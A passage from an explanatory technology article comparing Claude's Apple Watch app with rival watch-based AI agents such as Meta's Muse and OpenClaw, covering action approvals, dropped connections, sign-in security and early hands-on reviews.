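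Some of Claude's limits on the watch may come from Anthropic rather than Apple. Third-party running apps have long been able to read the watch's heart-rate sensor with the user's permission, so the missing health data looks like Anthropic's choice. Either company could have decided to make access to calendars and reminders read-only.

Outside apps can use a language model on the watch without a connection to the iPhone, which Siri AI needed in July. In a question-and-answer session for developers, Apple explained that its Foundation Models framework, which lets developers build a language model into their apps, needs only a network connection on the watch. The model can run on Apple's servers or come from another company, and Apple promised official support for Claude and Gemini. A cooking app could then use Claude to answer questions about a recipe on the watch, even if the user had never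 installed Anthropic's app. The cooking app wouldn't automatically have the user's Claude chats or connected tools.

### Muse and OpenClaw

Muse is Claude's closest rival in what it can do for the user. Apple Watch users can type or dictate to it, or call it, according to MacRumors' *Meta's Muse AI Agent Comes to Apple Watch* (2026). EconoTimes' *Meta Extends Muse AI Agent to Smartwatches With Voice and Text Access* (2026) reports that it works across linked accounts to handle email, arrange meetings and deal with bills, and that it can book reservations and order groceries.

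On Android watches, the Muse app is a remote control. *Your Wear OS watch can now run Meta's Muse AI agent* (Mehta, 2026) explains that the user can talk to the agent or approve its tasks from the wrist, but the agent needs the phone to run. Muse's cartoon mascot also takes up most of the watch's screen. If the mascot stays on screen during an approval, it leaves little room for the details of a payment or an email.

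AppleInsider's *Muse AI now available on Apple Watch, but don't bother with it* (2026) advised readers not to install Muse, arguing that its risks outweigh any benefit and that it raises privacy concerns. The privacy objection depends partly on how much someone trusts Meta, but the objection about risk also applies to Claude, because any agent that can send email in the user's name can send the wrong message.

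OpenClaw suits a more technical user. It is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computer or server and contact through apps on other devices. Its watch apps differ by system, according to the August release notes, *v2026.8.1*. On an Apple Watch, the user can read messages, reply and approve actions. On a Wear OS watch, the user can read recent transcripts, dictate replies, hold a continuous spoken conversation and stop a task, but can't approve actions.

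The August release also dealt with a problem that any approval app has to solve. If a user approves sending an invoice just as the connection drops, the watch may not receive confirmation that the approval arrived. If it sends the approval again, the customer could get two invoices, but if it doesn't, the customer might get none. OpenClaw now keeps the approval through restarts and retries, then compares the result on the phone and the watch, so an action is less likely to be lost or repeated. The developers also fixed a fault that let an outdated operation from the watch overwrite a current prompt or command.

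Anthropic's watch guide doesn't cover what happens if the connection drops during an approval. If that happens, the user can reopen the chat once the watch is back online and check whether the message went out before asking Claude again.

OpenClaw and Anthropic also made opposite choices about sign-in, at least on Android watches. OpenClaw's Wear OS app connects through the phone and stores no login details for the agent on the watch. The agent therefore doesn't work when the watch is far from the phone, whether the person using it is the owner out for a run or someone who found it. Claude's separate sign-in lets the owner use it without the phone, but a lost watch keeps access for up to about two weeks.

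WristClaw, an app by independent developer Matthias Sala, is a phone-free alternative for using OpenClaw on the Apple Watch. It needs the iPhone only for pairing and runs on watches as old as the Series 4, according to its App Store listing. It has too few ratings for the store to show an average, so there is little evidence of how well it works.

### Android watches

Keverenge asked Anthropic whether it plans a Wear OS app. Until one exists, even someone who pays for Claude and uses it daily on an Android phone can't continue a chat on a Pixel Watch or Galaxy Watch.

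Google brought Gemini to these watches in 2025, so their owners can already talk to an AI assistant without taking out their phones. Gemini's position there is much like Siri's on the Apple Watch, because Google makes both the assistant and the operating system. An app from Anthropic would have to offer something Gemini doesn't, most obviously access to existing Claude chats.

Few people will choose directly between Claude and Gemini on a watch, because most bought a watch to match their phone, and the watch determines which of the two they can use. Claude's watch app runs only on Apple Watch. iMagazine calls Anthropic the first of the three big makers of conversational AI to release an app for it, so if Google is one of the three, as seems likely, Gemini has no native Apple Watch app.

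### Did Anthropic beat OpenAI to the watch?

Several launch reports presented the release as a race. Erard (2026) wrote in the headline, *Claude se adelanta a ChatGPT y ya tiene app*, that Claude had got ahead of ChatGPT, and iMagazine made the same point. This is correct for official native apps, which the assistant's own maker builds for the watch.

Other modern AI assistants were on the Apple Watch before Claude. Meta released Muse about three weeks earlier, according to iMagazine, and Siri AI was already part of watchOS 27.

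People could also reach ChatGPT from an Apple Watch long before December 2026. The5krunner's *watchGPT added to Apple Watch Store* (2023) describes a $3.99 app from an outside developer that needed no iPhone app. It accepted spoken questions, read answers aloud and saved past conversations. The reviewer didn't think much of it. Claude users had Rover, which also works without the phone. Others built their own shortcuts, small automated routines that can pass a question to an assistant and return the answer.

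People could talk to a chatbot from a watch more than three and a half years before Anthropic released its app. The official app adds access to the user's existing account, so they can see chats from other devices, use their connected tools and approve actions. OpenAI could offer the same for ChatGPT, so Anthropic's lead from being first may not last long. OpenAI's full-duplex voice system might also make its app more pleasant to talk to.

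### The first reviews

Much of the early coverage is based on Anthropic's documentation rather than on tests of the app. GeekRadar and Keverenge explain the phone-free connection and the approvals largely as Anthropic's guide does, so their accounts aren't independent evidence that these features work. iMagazine, which published on launch day, relied on the description of the update and wrote that it was unclear whether the app worked without the phone. Anthropic's guide describes a phone-free connection, but that isn't a substitute for testing the app away from the phone.

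The most detailed hands-on report so far comes from the5krunner, who tried the app on an Apple Watch Ultra 4. Claude answered quickly but spoke a little slowly at the normal setting, one of three speeds. The reviewer disliked the default accent and preferred Buttery, one of the five voices. The speech also had small glitches, never more than one per conversation.

The reviewer called Claude "embarrassingly good" compared with even the latest Siri, although the Strava data the reviewer most wanted to discuss never arrived. The quality of the conversation evidently made up for much of that. Someone who mainly wants to add milk to a grocery list might prefer Siri AI, since Claude can't do that on the watch.

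Gizchina's writer also installed the app and liked it for short conversations. Two reviewers in the first days can show that the app works and what it feels like to use, but not how often it mishears people or loses its connection. Neither reviewer reported testing approvals on a busy street, where a mistake would be easiest to make.
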